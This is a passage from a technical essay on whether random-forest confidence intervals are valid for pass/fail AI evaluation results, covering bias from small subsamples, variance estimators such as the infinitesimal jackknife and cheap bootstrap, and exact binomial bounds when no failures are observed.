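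Large subsamples do not always cause this problem. If each tree returns the plain average of its subsample, the forest is the overall success rate, which is asymptotically normal even with s = n/2. Nearest-neighbour prediction is also asymptotically normal if s/n goes to zero. Real trees fall between these two cases. They split the data in different places, so the task that shares a leaf with x varies from tree to tree and the weight spreads over more tasks. How widely it spreads depends on the data. Xu and colleagues regard normality for large subsamples as an open question.

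Intervals based on the true variance reached the desired coverage in their simulations, which used 200 training examples, six features and subsamples of up to 100. But the simulated outcomes had normally distributed noise, and a weighted sum of normal variables is normal whatever the weights, so the nearest-neighbour forest would pass the same test. Wager and Athey's simulations, including one in which each tree draws on half of the data, also use normal noise. Neither set of simulations shows how a forest behaves when its outcomes are zeros and ones.

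The normal approximation is hardest to justify for highly reliable systems. With s/n = 0.01, the nearest-neighbour forest is about as precise as a plain average of 199 results. If the system fails 2% of the time, around four of those results are failures, and the distribution of a count that averages four is visibly skewed. A tester can check for this problem by calculating the weight the forest gives each test result at x. If a handful of results carry most of the weight, or the results with substantial weight include only a few failures, a symmetric interval based on the normal distribution is not trustworthy.

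### Which conditions AI test results meet

The theorems do not cover Zhou and colleagues' forests, because those forests use bootstrap samples and are not honest. Bootstrapping also puts each test result in most of the trees, so a small s/n no longer limits the influence of any one result. Wager and Athey exclude such forests because they have proved "remarkably resistant to classical statistical analysis".

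A tester can fix this by switching to software that grows honest trees on subsamples, such as the R package grf, which Athey and Wager helped to write. Honesty seems to reduce accuracy only modestly. Wager and Athey cite earlier work in which it made predictions worse on some standard datasets. But in their own comparison, honest and ordinary forests did about equally well at their best settings, and the honest ones were much less sensitive to leaf size.

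GPT-4o's ratings are ordinal features with whole-number values, and no software setting can make them continuous. Many tasks can therefore have exactly the same profile. No cut can separate them, so a leaf may end up with far more than 2k−1 examples. The proof that W₁ is large enough also assumes that there are no ties. Wager and Athey's theorems therefore don't cover this case. The forest's prediction may still be normal, and a profile shared by hundreds of tasks should be easier to estimate than one with no exact matches.

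Syrgkanis and Zampetakis (2020), in *Estimation and Inference with Trees and Forests in High Dimensions*, prove that the predictions of honest forests with yes/no features are asymptotically normal around the true value. A six-level scale can be rewritten as five yes/no features (is the level at least 1, at least 2, and so on), so the theorem could apply to it. But the theorem assumes that only r of the features matter and that each of these always improves the prediction by clearly more than any irrelevant feature does. The subsample size must be larger than about 2^r but grow more slowly than √n, so n must be well above 4^r, which is over a million questions for ten relevant features. The theorem also requires at least n² log n trees, or about 2.5 billion for a dataset of 16,108 questions.

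The rewriting can also violate Syrgkanis and Zampetakis's requirement that every combination of answers on the relevant features occur with some minimum probability. If two relevant questions come from the same scale, one combination is impossible, because a task can't be at level 3 or above, for example, without also being at level 2 or above. The theorem could still apply if each relevant scale mattered at only one threshold, for instance if reasoning demands made a difference only between levels 3 and 4.

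The table sets the conditions against an ordinary forest with scikit-learn's default settings, trained on pass/fail results with ordinal features.

| Condition | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Examples are i.i.d. | Cannot be checked from the results alone | It depends on how testers chose the tasks; it fails if they reacted to earlier results |
| Features have a density | Fails | Whole-number levels produce ties, and many profiles never occur |
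| Success probability is smooth | Cannot be checked | No tasks exist between two levels, and most profiles have no data |
| Outcome variance at x is not zero | Holds unless success or failure is certain | A run of successes can't distinguish 0.999 from 1 |
| Outcomes have no heavy tails | Holds | Every outcome is 0 or 1 |
| Trees use subsamples, with s/n going to zero | Fails | Each tree uses a bootstrap sample as large as the dataset |
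| Trees are honest | Fails | The same outcomes place the cuts and supply the averages |
| Trees are regular | Fails | The software allows very lopsided cuts, and ties can make leaves too large |
| Trees are random-split | Cannot be checked | A weak feature may lose to the other candidates at every cut |
| Trees are symmetric | Holds | Random sampling treats all rows alike |
| Trees average instead of voting | Holds | Some other software takes votes, and there it fails |
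| (s/n)R goes to zero | Cannot be checked | Nobody has worked out R for trees that choose cuts using the outcomes |
| There are enough trees | Fails for Wager and Athey's theorems | They assume that the randomness from growing trees has averaged out, and 100 trees leave a noticeable amount |

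## When the interval is centred on the wrong value

A normal limit around the expected forest prediction justifies an interval for the expected forest prediction. Whether that interval also covers the success probability μ(x) depends on the gap between the two, which statisticians call the bias. More exactly, it depends on the ratio r of the bias to the standard error. If predictions are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side covers μ(x) with probability

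$$\Phi(1.96-r)-\Phi(-1.96-r)$$

where Φ(z) is the area under the bell curve to the left of z. Coverage is 92% when the bias is half a standard error, 83% when it is one standard error, 48% at two and 15% at three. So it is not enough for the bias to shrink to zero as data accumulate. It has to shrink faster than the standard error, or coverage will never reach 95%.

### Why small subsamples cause bias

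Wager and Athey show the problem in an example with two features, where μ(x) = x₁ + x₂ and an honest forest predicts at the corner where both features are zero. (The sum can exceed 1, but a success probability that rises steadily away from a corner would behave in the same way.) Each leaf holds only a few of the s examples in a tree's subsample, so the leaf at the corner covers about 1/s of the area and its sides are about 1/√s long. Every example in that leaf has higher feature values than the corner itself, so the tree's prediction is too high by roughly 1/√s. Averaging many trees does nothing about this, because they all err in the same direction. It does reduce the variance, to about s/n. The ratio of bias to standard error is therefore about

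$$\frac{1/\sqrt{s}}{\sqrt{s/n}}=\frac{\sqrt n}{s}$$

The table shows what this means for 10,000 examples, with all constants set to one.

| Subsample size | Bias | Standard error | Coverage of μ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 48% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 95% |

Larger subsamples give better coverage, but they also make the interval much wider.

Mentch and Hooker's theorem requires s to grow more slowly than √n, which makes the ratio of bias to standard error grow without limit. Suppose s = n^0.4. Going from 10,000 examples to a million reduces the bias from 0.16 to 0.06 and the standard error from 0.06 to 0.016. Coverage of μ(x) therefore falls from 29% to 2%, even though the forest is more accurate and the normal limit still holds.

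### How large the subsamples have to be

To centre the limit on μ(x), Wager and Athey require s to grow like n^β, with

$$1-\left(1+\frac{d}{\pi}\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\log(1/(1-\alpha))}\right)^{-1}<\beta<1$$

Here d is the number of features, α is the smallest share of the examples that a cut may leave on either side, and π/d is the smallest chance that any given feature has of being used for a cut. The most favourable values the theorem allows are α = 0.2 and π = 1. The ratio of logarithms is then 7.21, and the smallest permitted subsample, as a share of the data, is

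$$\frac{s}{n}=n^{-1/(1+7.21d)}$$

Zhou and colleagues' dataset had 16,108 questions and 19 features. The next table shows the formula's results for that dataset and for the same number of questions with fewer features.

| Features | Smallest share of 16,108 examples per tree | Examples needed before one tenth is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | about 10¹⁵ |
| 5 | 77% | about 10³⁷ |
| 19 | 93% | about 10¹³⁸ |

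With 19 features, each tree would need about 15,000 of the 16,108 questions. But the normal limit also requires s(log n)^d/n to go to zero, and at these values it is about 5 × 10¹⁸. Both conditions hold for large enough n, since any power of n outgrows any power of log n, but no real dataset is close to that size.

These figures set unknown constants to one, and the bound on s is sufficient but not necessary. In the two-feature example, any s that grows faster than √n is enough, whereas the bound requires n^0.935. For 10,000 examples, these rates give 100 and 5,500. The bound is loose because its proof combines two worst cases. It assumes that x always lands on the small side of a cut, and so reaches a leaf after few cuts, but that each cut shortens the leaf by only a fifth. With uniformly distributed features, a cut that leaves x with a fifth of the examples shortens the leaf by about four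 fifths.

A less pessimistic calculation assumes that the leaves are roughly cubes, so a leaf with 1/s of the volume has sides of length s^(−1/d). With 19 features and subsamples of 10,000, that length is 0.62. Even a leaf with a single example then covers about three levels of every six-level scale, so tasks in the same leaf are not very similar. If all the features matter about equally, the bias falls below the standard error only when s exceeds n^(d/(d+2)), which is about 6,400 of the 16,108 questions, or 40%. Subsamples of one tenth of the questions would be large enough only if there were about 30 billion questions.

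### Coverage in simulations

Wager and Athey tested their intervals on causal forests, which estimate how much a treatment changes an outcome for people with given features. Each tree compares treated and untreated people in the same leaf, and the theory is otherwise much the same as for random forests. In the hardest test, the true effect depended on only two features and rose steeply to a peak in the corner where both were at their highest. The data had 10,000 examples, and each tree used 2,000 of them. The 95% intervals covered the true effect 94% of the time when the data contained only those two features, but 73% of the time when six irrelevant features were added. The mean squared error rose only from 0.02 to 0.03, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the drop in coverage.

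In an easier test, the treatment had no effect on anyone, and the only difficulty was that treated and untreated people differed in other ways that could be mistaken for an effect. With 500 examples, coverage was 95% with two features and 85% with 30.

A third test shows how much the subsample size matters. The effect again depended on two of the eight features, but it levelled off well before the corner.

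| Share of the data in each tree | Coverage with 1,000 examples | Coverage with 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 56% |
| 20% | 20% | 70% |
| 25% | 31% | 74% |
| 33% | 53% | 80% |
| 50% | 86% | 87% |
| 67% | 70% | 91% |

Wager and Athey found that coverage was close to 95% wherever the mean squared error matched the estimated variance, which supports their view that bias causes most of the failures. The 70% coverage in the last row is probably an exception. Larger subsamples normally raise the true variance, but the estimated variance fell there, so the variance estimate itself seems to be wrong.

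In the table, coverage is best when each tree uses at least half of the data, but the argument for a bell curve requires that fraction, s/n, to be small. The simulations don't reveal this conflict because they use normally distributed noise instead of pass/fail outcomes.

Coverage is also lower when more features affect the outcome. With 5,000 examples and 12 features, it was 86% when two features did, 76% when four did and 59% when six did. Zhou and colleagues' scales measure 18 demands, and more than two of them probably affect whether a language model succeeds.

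Growing several forests with increasing subsample sizes can reveal bias. If the prediction for a task keeps moving in one direction by more than a standard error, the smaller subsamples are too small. A stable prediction is weaker evidence that the bias is small, because the forests could all be biased by a similar amount. With 19 features, going from 1,600 examples per tree to 16,000 shortens the sides of a cubic leaf only from 0.68 to 0.60.

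### Why forests understate the highest risks

Wager and Athey warn that forests, like other methods that average over neighbours, can "fill the valleys and flatten the peaks" of the true function, especially near the edge of the feature space. The most dangerous tasks are at a peak of the failure risk, so all their neighbours are safer. Suppose the risk is 40% for the most demanding tasks, 20% for tasks one step easier and 10% for tasks two steps easier. A forest that gives these groups a quarter, a half and a quarter of its weight predicts a risk of 22.5% for the most demanding tasks. With a standard error of three percentage points, the interval runs from about 17% to 28%. Someone who took its upper end as a cautious estimate would still underestimate the risk by about 12 points.

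Conversely, the forest overestimates the risk of the safest tasks, because all their neighbours are riskier. The two errors can cancel in an overall success rate, so the overall rate can look right even when the estimates for individual tasks are wrong. Honest trees don't solve this, because they still average over everything in the leaf.

The direction of the bias depends on where the test data are as well as on the shape of μ. Cattaneo, Klusowski and Underwood (2025), in *Inference with Mondrian Random Forests*, derived an explicit formula for a simplified forest that places its cuts at random without looking at the data. Its leaves have sides of about 1/λ, where the analyst chooses λ. If the functions are smooth enough and x is not on the edge of the feature space, the main part of the bias is

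$$\frac{1}{2\lambda^2}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2\mu}{\partial x_j^2}+\frac{1}{f}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial x_j}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right]$$

where f is the density of the tasks. The first sum measures curvature. It is positive at the bottom of a valley in the success probability, so the forest overstates success there. The second sum is positive when tasks become more common in the direction in which success becomes more likely. Neighbours on the easy side then outnumber those on the hard side and pull the prediction up. Zhou and colleagues' collection has few questions hard enough to defeat the strongest models, so for those models both terms are likely to make difficult tasks look safer than they are.

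### Single trees can fail without any bias

Cattaneo, Klusowski and Tian (2024) prove in *On the Pointwise Behavior of Recursive Partitioning* that a single tree can be badly wrong for some tasks even when every task has the same success probability, so that averaging over neighbours causes no bias. They begin with a tree that makes one cut on one feature. Because there is no real pattern to find, the usual rule places the cut according to chance variation in the results. Averages of small groups vary the most, so the cut often splits off a small group with unusual results at one end of the feature's range. In the limit of large n, where n is the number of tasks, there is at least a 37% chance that one side of the cut has no more than √n tasks (100 out of 10,000) and at least an 18% chance that it has no more than n^¼ (ten out of 10,000).

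As a result, the largest error across all profiles shrinks more slowly than any power of n. Honesty helps only a little, because fresh outcomes remove the unusual run of results but the leaf still has very few examples. In deeper trees, the problem recurs at every level. Even if a tree uses fresh outcomes at each level, its largest error does not go to zero once the depth reaches some multiple of log log n (log log n is about 3 for a billion examples). The mean squared error over all tasks is still close to the best possible, because few tasks fall in the tiny leaves.

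In *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects*, Cattaneo, Klusowski and Yu (2026) extend these results to causal trees with any fixed number of features. Honesty improves their lower bound on the error by a factor of only √(log log n), about 1.5 for 10,000 examples. In a test based on data from a US job-training experiment, they shuffled the features to break any link with the outcomes, and the errors were again largest where examples were sparse. Some leaves may stay small however much data there is, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors around a single tree's estimate may not have 95% coverage.

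Wager and Athey's theorem rules out these tiny leaves by requiring every cut to leave at least a share α of the examples on each side. Cattaneo and colleagues point out that the standard cutting rule does not meet this condition, so the theorem applies to a more restricted algorithm than the one most people run. The restriction can also add bias. If α = 0.2, a tree needs at least three cuts to isolate a group with 1% of the tasks, while an unrestricted tree might need only one. If an AI system's failures are concentrated in a group that small, the restricted tree may not separate them from the safe tasks nearby.

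When μ is constant, forests largely fix the failure of single trees because the tiny leaves fall in different places in different trees. Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) prove that, for a forest of honest one-cut trees, the expected squared error at every profile can be as low as that of a plain average of all n outcomes. Subsampling alone reduces the error to the order of s/n. Reaching the lower error also requires a large number of features, with each cut choosing from only a small random share of them.

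But the proof requires s to grow more slowly than n^⅓, and subsamples that small cause no bias only because μ is constant. When μ varies, the small subsamples that protect a forest from the instability of its trees can also centre its interval on the wrong value. In Wager and Athey's two-feature example, a forest with 10,000 examples and subsamples of 20 would have a bias of about five standard errors.

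### Correcting the bias

The bound on s is lower if only a few features matter, since leaves then need to be short only in those directions. Gérard Biau proved in 2012 that the bias of a simplified forest can be much smaller in this case. Wager and Athey think a similar argument might lower their bound, but they left it to future work. In their simulations, however, coverage fell to 73% even though only two of the eight features mattered.

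A tester could reduce the bias by keeping only two or three features, chosen on separate data. But the interval would then be for the average success rate over all tasks with, say, the same reasoning level and volume, whatever their other demands. That may be good enough for rough screening, but a group that looks safe on average could contain a dangerous kind of task.

Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues (2019), in *Local Linear Forests*, keep all the features and change the final step. Instead of taking a weighted average of the outcomes, a local linear forest uses the same kind of weights, wᵢ, to fit a sloping surface around x:

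$$\min_{m,\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\bigl(Y_i-m-(X_i-x)\cdot\theta\bigr)^2+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The prediction is m, the height of the surface at x. The penalty c keeps the slopes θ from fitting noise. If most of the neighbours are easier than x, the slopes correct for the difference. In Wager and Athey's two-feature example, μ is exactly linear, so without the penalty the fit would remove all the bias.

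Friedberg and colleagues compared an ordinary forest with a local linear forest on 500 simulated examples with 20 features, only one of which affected the outcome. The ordinary forest's intervals were visibly off-centre, while the local linear forest's were shorter and contained the true value more often. The local linear correction also reduced the estimated error on real survey data with yes/no answers, but that comparison did not measure coverage.

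Friedberg and colleagues assume in their own limit theorem that μ is twice continuously differentiable, which slightly reduces the minimum s. For 19 features and 16,108 questions, with the same favourable values as before, the smallest permitted subsample falls from 93% of the data to 90%. The method corrects for slope but not curvature, so it can still flatten a rounded peak. It can also predict a success probability below 0 or above 1, because some examples can have negative weights. This is most likely for very reliable systems, whose success probabilities are already close to 1.

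The Mondrian forests that gave the bias formula also allow a more direct correction. The main part of their bias is proportional to 1/λ², so a weighted combination of two forests with different values of λ can cancel it. If the second forest uses 1.5λ, the weights are −0.8 for the first and 1.8 for the second. Suppose the true failure risk is 40% and the first forest predicts 31%, an error of nine points. The second forest's error should then be 9/1.5² = 4 points, so it predicts 36%. The combination gives 1.8 × 36 − 0.8 × 31 = 40%. Adding forests with other values of λ removes smaller parts of the bias in the same way.

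Cattaneo and colleagues prove that intervals around the corrected prediction cover μ(x) at the stated rate in the limit, and they bound the error in coverage for a given n up to a constant. Their proof requires neither honest trees nor balanced cuts. However, the correction increases the variance. Their formulas imply that correcting with two forests makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large with one feature and 1.9 times as large with two features, if λ stays the same.

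The method suits problems with few features. The cuts don't depend on the outcomes, so they aren't concentrated on the features that matter, and the effective number of examples behind a prediction is about n/λ^d. With 19 features, even λ = 2 would reduce 16,108 questions to about 0.03 of an effective example. The theorem also covers only profiles in the interior of the feature space, because the correction does not remove the extra bias at the edges. Tasks at the top level of a demand scale, which an AI system is most likely to fail, are on the edge.

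## Estimating the width of the interval

An interval centred on the right value also needs the right width, which depends on a standard error that the tester must estimate from a single dataset. If the estimate is half the true standard error, a nominal 95% interval covers its target only 67% of the time. Statisticians have proposed several ways to estimate a forest's standard error, all of which measure how much predictions differ between trees or forests grown on different parts of the data.

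### Sampling noise and Monte Carlo noise

Statisticians call the luck in the test results sampling noise, and the randomness from growing a limited number of trees Monte Carlo noise. O'Connell (2026), in *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures*, separates the two with an exact identity for a forest of B trees:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{forest})=\frac{1}{B}\,v+\Bigl(1-\frac{1}{B}\Bigr)c$$

Here v is the variance of a single tree's prediction and c is the covariance between two trees grown on the same data. Adding trees shrinks the first term towards zero but does not change c.

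Suppose every tree predicts 0 or 1, the average prediction is 0.92, and c is 0.0004. Then v is 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074. With 100 trees, the standard error is 0.034. With 10,000 trees, it is 0.020, and only more test results could reduce it much further.

Many variance methods estimate only c, assuming the forest has enough trees to make the other term negligible. In this example, a 95% interval based on c alone would cover the expected forest prediction about 76% of the time with 100 trees. O'Connell proposes a method that includes both terms and applies to pass/fail outcomes. However, it treats the tested profiles as fixed, so it leaves out the variation due to which tasks the tester happened to draw.

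### The infinitesimal jackknife

The best-known estimate of the sampling noise reuses the trees already in the forest. Wager, Hastie and Efron (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, studied this formula for trees grown on bootstrap samples:

$$\hat V_{IJ}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}_b\bigl(N_{bi},\,T_b\bigr)^2$$

N is the number of times example i appears in the sample for tree b, and T is that tree's prediction at x. The covariance is taken across the trees. If trees that include a failed task tend to predict lower success than trees that leave it out, that task's covariance is negative, and its square adds to the estimated variance. A task that doesn't affect the predictions adds nothing. The method is called the "infinitesimal jackknife" because each covariance approximates how fast the forest's prediction would change if example i counted slightly more.

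In the simplest case, each "tree" returns the average outcome in its bootstrap sample, and the formula gives the usual variance of a success rate. The covariance for example i is (Yᵢ − p)/n, where p is the overall success rate, and the squared covariances add up to p(1−p)/n. With 92 successes in 100 tasks, the standard error is 0.027, as before. For trees grown on subsamples of size s drawn without replacement, Wager and Athey multiply the sum by n(n−1)/(n−s)².

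With a limited number of trees, each covariance contains Monte Carlo noise. Squaring the covariance turns this noise into a positive error, and the formula adds up n such errors. Wager and colleagues show that the total is about nv/B. For Zhou and colleagues' 16,108 questions and 100 trees, with v = 0.074 as above, this is about 12. The estimated standard error would be 3.4 for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1.

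The remedy is to subtract an estimate of this error:

$$\hat V_{IJ\text{-}U}=\hat V_{IJ}-\frac{n}{B}\,\hat v$$

where v̂ is the observed variance of the tree predictions. This removes the bias but not the noise. By Wager and colleagues' approximation, the corrected variance estimate in this example would still have a standard deviation of 0.13, when the variance to be estimated is 0.0004. About half of the estimates would be negative. Reducing that standard deviation to a tenth of the true variance would take about 370,000 trees. This is less forbidding than it sounds, since at the speed of Zhou and colleagues' forests it would take no more than about four hours on a laptop.

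Wager and colleagues conclude that the number of trees must grow like n^1.5 without the correction but only like n with it. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021) finds that the number must grow faster than n. The two results use different standards. With about n trees, the Monte Carlo noise is comparable to the sampling noise, but a valid interval requires the ratio of the estimated variance to the true variance to approach 1, and with that many trees it doesn't.

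Brokamp, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of Resampling and Recursive Partitioning Methods in Random Forest*, found the infinitesimal jackknife much more accurate when trees were built from subsamples instead of bootstrap samples, and when features were selected by a method less prone to favouring certain variables. The correction in ranger, a popular R package, assumes that a tree's prediction is independent of which examples it was trained on. *The Infinitesimal Jackknife and Combinations of Models* (2022) points out that this strong assumption introduces a further bias.

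Even an unlimited number of trees would not make the variance estimate exact. With bootstrap samples, the infinitesimal jackknife tends to underestimate the variance, while the ordinary jackknife, which compares trees trained with and without each example, tends to overestimate it. On one dataset in *Confidence Intervals for Random Forests*, the two estimates settled at 0.067 and 0.093.

A small standard error can also accompany a poor prediction. Wager and colleagues trained forests to recognise spam from 3,065 e-mails with 57 features. When each split could choose from only five random features, nearly all the standard errors were below 0.1. But where this forest predicted 0.8, a forest choosing from 19 features tended to make the same classification with more confidence. They took this as a sign that bias was limiting the first forest. More data would probably not have changed its less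 confident predictions much.

### How grf compares groups of trees

The R package grf uses a different method called the bootstrap of little bags. It draws a random half of the dataset, grows a small group of trees using only that half, and repeats this with many other halves. If the groups' average predictions differ more than Monte Carlo noise alone would produce, the excess must come from the data.

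Halves are convenient because of a coincidence in the arithmetic. The average of a random half of n results differs from the average of all n with a variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one result. That is also the sampling variance of the full average. For groups of ℓ trees, the estimate is

$$\hat V=(\text{variance between groups})-\frac{1}{\ell-1}\,(\text{variance within groups})$$

By default, grf grows 2,000 trees in pairs. Suppose the variance between pairs is 0.0077 and the variance within them is 0.0073. Subtracting the second from the first gives a variance estimate of 0.0004, or a standard error of 0.02. But because the estimate is a small difference between two much larger numbers, its Monte Carlo noise with 1,000 pairs is about 0.0005, which is more than the estimate. Growing the same 2,000 trees in 200 groups of ten would reduce the noise to about 0.00019. The subtraction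 can also give a negative variance, so grf applies a Bayesian adjustment that keeps the estimate non-negative.

The method is consistent under the conditions of the normal limit, which include s/n going to zero. At grf's default subsample size, s = n/2, it can overestimate the variance. Every tree in a group then uses the whole half, so the method in effect measures how much a single tree varies from half to half. Splitting a tree's variance into the effects of single examples (W₁), pairs (W₂) and so on, as before, gives

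$$\hat V\approx\tfrac12W_1+\tfrac34W_2+\tfrac78W_3+\dots\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\text{forest})\approx\tfrac12W_1+\tfrac14W_2+\tfrac18W_3+\dots$$

The effects of single examples get the right weight, but the joint effects of pairs count three times as much as they should.

### Unbiased estimates when subsamples are large

Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating all the effects together. The variance of a complete forest equals the variance of a single tree minus the average spread of the trees around the forest's prediction. The spread is easy to measure. To estimate the variance of a single tree, they grow trees in matched groups whose subsamples have no examples in common. These trees are independent, so they differ as much as trees grown on new data would. Subtracting the spread then gives an unbiased estimate for any s up to n/2, though random feature selection may distort it.

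An unbiased variance estimate can still vary a lot between datasets, and the interval is too narrow whenever the estimate is low. Xu and colleagues therefore also average the estimate over ten artificial profiles close to x. They compared the methods in the simulations described earlier, with 200 training examples and normal noise. The table shows the results for their first design, with 20,000 trees and intervals meant to have 90% coverage.

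| Method | Error in variance, s = n/2 | Coverage, s = n/2 | Coverage, s = n/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimal jackknife | +103.5% | 96.6% | 87.8% |
| Balance method | −64.1% | 65.4% | 86.3% |
| Matched groups | −0.2% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Matched groups, smoothed | +2.3% | 88.7% | 88.9% |

The balance method estimates only the effect of one shared example, but two subsamples of 100 from 200 examples share 50 on average. The method therefore misses most of the variance, and its intervals are about 40% too narrow. The infinitesimal jackknife's intervals are about 40% too wide. Xu and colleagues obtained those figures from grf, so the 96.6% may really describe little bags, and the extra weight on joint effects would explain the overestimate.

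Coverage in this table is the share of intervals that contain the expected forest prediction, not the true value μ(x). Xu and colleagues chose this target because they were testing variance estimates and the forest itself may be biased. Intervals from a method with 88.7% coverage here could contain μ(x) far less often.

Xu and colleagues' proof that the estimated variance approaches the true variance also requires the subsample size s to grow more slowly than √n. For 200 examples, √n is about 14, and every subsample size they tested was larger. When s exceeds n/2, any two subsamples must overlap, and the methods become unreliable. With subsamples of 80% of the data, the unsmoothed version of their own method overestimated the variance by 137% in the first design. The infinitesimal jackknife's estimate was 6% too low in that design and 176% too high in the other. Xu and colleagues advise against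 subsamples above n/2, but Wager and Athey's condition for centring the interval on μ(x), taken at face value, would require subsamples containing 93% of Zhou and colleagues' questions.

The smoothing step is also unlikely to help when task levels are whole numbers. Xu and colleagues place the artificial profiles as far from x as the nearest training example. If a training task has exactly the same profile as x, that distance is zero, so the artificial profiles are all identical to x and averaging over them changes nothing.

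### The cheap bootstrap

A more direct approach is to regrow the forest on resampled data and measure how much its prediction changes. An ordinary bootstrap repeats this hundreds of times, which takes a lot of computation when each forest has thousands of trees. *Enhancing Statistical-Computational Balance in Uncertainty Quantification of Bagging* (RoyChowdhury and Lam, 2026) shows that a few repetitions can be enough.

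The tester grows a forest on the original n test results, then draws n results from them with replacement and grows a new forest with the same settings. After R repetitions, the interval is

$$\hat\mu\pm t_R\,S,\qquad S^2=\frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\hat\mu_r-\hat\mu)^2$$

where μ̂ is the original prediction and μ̂ᵣ is the prediction of the r-th regrown forest. The multiplier t comes from Student's t distribution with R degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is 12.7 with one repetition and 2.57 with five, compared with 1.96 for the normal distribution. If the original forest predicts 0.92 and five regrown ones predict 0.90, 0.93, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.95, then S is 0.0195 and the interval runs from 0.87 to 0.97.

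The method works because, in large samples, the regrown forests' predictions scatter around the original prediction just as the original prediction scatters around its target. These errors are approximately independent and normal with the same variance, so the ratio of the original prediction's error to the spread of the regrown predictions follows a t distribution, whatever that variance is. The t distribution gives a wider interval than the normal distribution would, which compensates for having so few repetitions.

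RoyChowdhury and Lam compare the conditions under which different methods have proven coverage. The table gives their main entries, with constants left out.

| Method | Number of trees | Subsample size | Proven coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval with a separate variance estimate | Any growing number, plus those for the variance | Slower than √n | Yes, if the variance estimate is consistent |
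| Infinitesimal jackknife, ideal forest | Unlimited | n^β, with β above a minimum | Yes |
| Infinitesimal jackknife, practical forest | About n | n^β, with β above a minimum | Unknown |
| Ordinary bootstrap | Unlimited | Unknown | Unknown |
| Cheap bootstrap | Somewhat more than n/s | Slower than n^¼ | Yes |

RoyChowdhury and Lam simulated an outcome that depended on four of five features and had normal noise, with up to 4,000 examples. Coverage approached 95% as the number of examples, n, grew, even with one repetition. Going from one repetition to five made the intervals much shorter, and further repetitions added little. Too few trees made the intervals wider and more conservative. They suggest a default of about 0.75n trees per forest. For 16,108 questions and five repetitions, that means about 72,000 trees in all.

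The proof has demanding conditions. For 16,108 questions, n^¼ is about 11, so taken literally the theorem covers only trees grown on fewer than a dozen questions each. It also requires the leaf containing x to hold at least a fixed share of the subsample, such as a tenth. The leaf then cannot keep shrinking around x as data accumulate, so the bias generally doesn't disappear. RoyChowdhury and Lam state that their target is the expected forest prediction and that showing the interval covers μ(x) would need separate arguments.

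The proof also requires that replacing one example changes the leaf's membership by at most one example. Ordinary trees violate this condition because changing one outcome can move a cut. The simulated trees used outcomes to place their cuts, so the good results suggest that the method can work beyond the conditions of its proof, but they don't show how it behaves with pass/fail outcomes.

### When no nearby test has failed

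All of these methods estimate uncertainty from differences between predictions, so they fail when the predictions are all the same. Suppose the AI system succeeded on every test that shares a leaf with x in any of the trees. Every tree then predicts a failure risk of zero. This makes the matched-group estimate zero, along with all the covariances in the infinitesimal jackknife and the variances between and within groups in grf's basic calculation. In the cheap bootstrap, the resampled data contain no new failures, so the regrown forests will usually predict zero too. The "95% interval" for the failure risk then contains only zero.

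A forest can easily predict a failure risk of zero by luck. If the true risk is 0.5% and the prediction is based on 200 independent results from similar tasks, there will be no failures among them in 37% of studies. Growing more trees doesn't help, because it adds no test results. Mayala and colleagues prove, for their simplified forest, that training on data with a larger share of failures and then converting the predictions back can reduce the variance when failures are rare. This doesn't help either when the forest predicts zero, because zero converts back to zero.

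A plain success rate has the same problem, and there the solution is well known. If a system's failure risk is p, the chance of no failures in n independent tests is (1−p)ⁿ. The exact binomial bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the risk of failure is 1.0%. If the risk were any higher, a run of 300 successes would have had less than a 5% chance. The two-sided 95% interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, has an upper end of 1.2%. A tester needs 2,995 tests without a failure to bring the one-sided bound down to 0.1%.

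The normal interval's upper end is still too low after the first failure. With one failure in 200 tests, it is 1.5%, compared with 2.8% for the exact two-sided interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, with 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The simulated systems had accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most were far from the extremes, where the normal interval is worst.

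Bootstrap intervals, which resample the results, are no better. In simulations with 15 to 100 pass/fail results, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports that nominal 95% bootstrap intervals had 82.5% coverage overall and 16.6% in the worst setting. The Wilson interval, an approximation designed for proportions, had 95.3% coverage overall and 90.8% in the worst setting. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over the exact interval, which they consider wider than necessary. The extra width may be worthwhile for a claim that a system is safe, because the exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every failure risk if the tests are independent.

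To apply the exact bound near a profile x, the tester must decide which tests count as nearby. This choice can't depend on the outcomes being counted, because drawing a boundary around a run of successes would make almost any system look safe. One valid method is to grow the forest on half of the data and define a group of tasks for which it predicts a low failure risk. The tester then counts the failures among the group's tasks in the other half. If there are 300 such tasks with no failures and the data are i.i.d., the 1.0% bound applies, however biased the forest is. But it applies to the group's average failure risk, so a tenth of the tasks could still have a 10% risk if the rest had none.

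## From one kind of task to a whole system's score

Suppose a tester has a valid 95% interval for the failure risk of each of 100 task types. A buyer will probably ask for something these intervals don't directly give, such as the average failure risk over the buyer's own workload or the task type the system handles worst.

### Why averaging the intervals fails

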